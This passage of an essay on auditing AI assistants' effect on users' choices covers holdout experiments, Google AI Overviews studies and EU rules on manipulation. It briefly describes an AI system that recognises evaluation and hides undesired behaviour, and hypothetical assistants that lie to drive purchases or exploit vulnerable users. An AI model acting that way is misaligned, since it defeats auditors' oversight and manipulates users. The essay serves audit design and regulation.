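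The volunteers were people the researchers had contacted personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for the public. The large effects of position on clicks also may not carry over to purchases. Clicking a link takes almost no effort, and when Salvi and colleagues' chatbot merely showed sponsored books first, it had little effect on which book people chose.

### Hiding Google's AI Overviews

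Google's AI Overviews resemble a chat assistant's answers more than a list of links does. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to use a Chrome extension for two weeks in early 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. It also recorded when Google had produced an overview, so the researchers could compare those searches across both groups, much as ghost-ad records allow in advertising. The figures below are from PPC Land's report on a June revision of the study.

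| Searches for which Google produced an overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search, excluding ads | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches without any such click | 73% | 54% |

*The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) found that showing the overview reduced these clicks by 39.8%. When Google produced no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as they should if the extension changed nothing else. Over 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change to their search pages or weren't sure.

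The trial is good evidence that AI-written answers change what people do next, but weaker evidence about shopping. The effect was clear for searches for information, which made up 71% of the total. The 12% of searches in which people wanted to buy or do something showed no clear effect, though there were too few to rule one out. The researchers counted clicks and did not measure what people believed or bought.

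A third group had to use Google's AI Mode, which resembles a chat assistant. Many of them removed the extension or installed another one to escape AI Mode. Those who remained rated their satisfaction with Google Search about 1.1 points lower on a five-point scale than people with the ordinary page. Because so many left, the trial can't show how AI Mode affects a typical user. An audit that makes the service much worse can lose the participants it needs. The European Commission's case against Google included an experiment on Bing that ended after a week for a similar reason.

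An extension could also hide suggestions or reorder lists on a chat assistant's website, but this would be harder than on a search page. If the assistant suggests a watch, its reply may mention the watch in several sentences, so hiding them could leave obvious gaps. The assistant's record of the conversation would still contain the suggestion, so its next message might refer to a watch the user had never heard of. Randomizing the order of a list would cause fewer problems, but would measure only the effect of order. Extensions also don't work in most phone apps.

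Outsiders would also struggle to recruit enough people. Detecting the rise from 4% to 6% in the watch example, with 80% power, would take about 1,900 people in each group, all of whom would have to mention training for a race. Agarwal and Sen had 770 people in their two main groups, and could measure clicks well because each person made dozens of searches.

### What only the company can do

The company can withhold a suggestion before the assistant writes its reply, so the rest of the conversation still makes sense. It can do this in every app and for millions of users, and it can keep some new users in a holdout group from the day they join. It can also freeze the assistant's memory to separate changes in users from changes in what the assistant knows about them.

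But the company may want a particular result, and it could choose a baseline that favors it or publish results only for the groups that support its claim. An outside auditor should therefore set the plan, check the random draws and receive the data for every user in the test. Running the test on ordinary conversations also makes it harder for the assistant to behave differently during an audit. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give the example of an AI system that learns to recognize when it is being evaluated, stops its undesired behavior and resumes it afterwards.

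European law gives outsiders some access. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's online platform law. The rules for very large services apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so they don't cover smaller assistants. ChatGPT must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that its new obligations cover systemic risks (including risks to online shoppers), independent audits and researchers' access to data.

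Under Article 40 of the DSA, researchers vetted by a national regulator can obtain data for studying systemic risks in the EU, but they cannot make a company run an experiment. They could ask for the results of holdouts that OpenAI has already run, or for logs that record which suggestions it withheld at random. If OpenAI had never withheld any, they would have to use the methods for analyzing ordinary logs. The audits that the DSA requires check whether a company meets its obligations under the law, not what share of purchases its suggestions cause.

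### Could a holdout prove illegal manipulation?

A ban in the EU's AI Act resembles the definition of a persuadable. Article 5(1)(a) covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, causing them to "take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

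The ban is still in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. According to the online guide *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the amendment did not roll back any rules that already applied, and it added two prohibitions that apply from December 2.

A holdout can provide evidence that people made decisions they would not otherwise have made. In the watch audit, at least two of every 100 users bought the watch only because of the suggestion. But this doesn't show that the assistant used a forbidden technique, impaired anyone's judgment or did significant harm.

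A different baseline would bring the experiment closer to the legal test. Suppose the assistant falsely tells users that the watch's price will rise at midnight. The auditor should have the assistant suggest the watch to everyone but leave out the lie for a random half, because comparing the full message with silence would mix the effect of the lie with the effect of hearing about the watch. If 6% buy with the lie and 5% without it, the lie caused at least one purchase per 100 users. This test is defensible only if the assistant is already telling the lie, so that the test exposes nobody new and protects half the users. Harm would still need separate proof, and buying an unnecessary watch would rarely be a significant harm.

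Regulators don't need an experiment to enforce the ban. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding. The guidelines require a plausible causal link, but the effect need not have happened yet. They also use the "average consumer" standard from EU consumer law. Courts and authorities judge how such a person would typically react, without needing proof that a certain percentage of people changed their decisions. Under the guidelines, however, authorities should also consider available information about how a system affects behavior in real life. A holdout would provide much better information of this kind than acceptance rates.

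A holdout that found no average effect wouldn't necessarily clear a company. When manipulation is personalized, the guidelines allow authorities to consider its effect on specific individuals. Article 5(1)(b) also bans systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. An assistant could treat most users well and exploit a few, as the simulated therapist did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so uplift by group is important evidence.

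For ordinary shopping suggestions, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is probably more relevant. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have made, and it doesn't require significant harm. An assistant that hid a manufacturer's payment for a suggestion could break this law even if every buyer could afford the watch.

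### When is a large effect bad for users?

Informing people also changes what they choose. If the assistant correctly tells a runner that the watch she was about to buy has no GPS, and she buys a different one, it has caused that purchase and probably left her better off. An auditor who finds a large effect on choices therefore also has to measure whether people were better off.

Returns are one such measure. Return rates fell when shoppers had access to the livestream assistant, but an overall rate may not show how often people return the purchases a suggestion causes. Suppose that in the watch audit, 40 of every 1,000 holdout users buy the watch and 4 return it, while 60 of every 1,000 users who get the suggestion buy it and 9 return it. The suggestion adds 20 purchases and 5 returns. If it doesn't affect how often people return watches they would have bought anyway, 25% of the extra watches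 come back, compared with 10% in the holdout.

To measure regret, the auditor could ask everyone in both groups a few weeks later whether they would make the same choice again, including people who bought nothing, since some of them may wish they had bought the watch. The auditor could then tell all buyers whether the manufacturer pays the assistant's developer and offer them a free return. If buyers who got the suggestion returned the watch much more often than buyers in the holdout, some of the suggestion's effect probably depended on people not knowing about the payment.

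These measures are sometimes inconclusive. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's trial rated Google Search about equally whether or not they saw overviews, and the time they spent on the websites they visited didn't clearly differ. Agarwal and Sen conclude in ProMarket that overviews take visits away from publishers without measurably improving users' experience. But the ratings don't show that overviews made users worse off either, and saving a few seconds per search might not change a rating on a five-point scale.

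Some people would treat influence itself as a harm, whatever the returns and surveys show, partly on grounds of autonomy. In its guidelines, the European Commission justifies the ban on manipulation partly by human dignity, which is at stake when a system treats people as tools for someone else's ends. Satisfaction is also poor evidence when a system has changed what satisfies people. For example, Bob came to love conspiracy theories because a recommender showed them to him, so he would report no regret.

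The number of people an assistant reaches strengthens this case. ChatGPT has a declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). If its suggestions led 1% of them to buy one brand instead of another, that would shift about 1.6 million purchases. Each buyer might be happy, but one company would have decided which brand lost those sales, and that brand could go out of business.

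An assistant that gives advice can't avoid influencing people. In the search experiment, whichever result came first gained clicks, and some result has to come first. A rule against influence would favor assistants that suggest only what people were going to choose anyway, and these would be useless to a newcomer who wants to discover a restaurant. The rule would also treat giving someone a good reason the same as deceiving them. The legal researcher Théo Antunes distinguishes five forms of AI influence and regards only persuasion through logical reasoning as positive, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. The EU guidelines likewise exclude lawful persuasion from the AI Act's ban on manipulation.

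The objections are convincing when applied to individual users. Someone who asks for advice, gets accurate reasons and stands by the choice after learning who paid for the suggestion has not been harmed just because the advice worked. But the concern about concentrated power remains even if every user is in that position. That concern is a reason to measure and publish the total effect of an assistant's suggestions, and to require stronger evidence of benefit when that effect is large and the developer profits from it.
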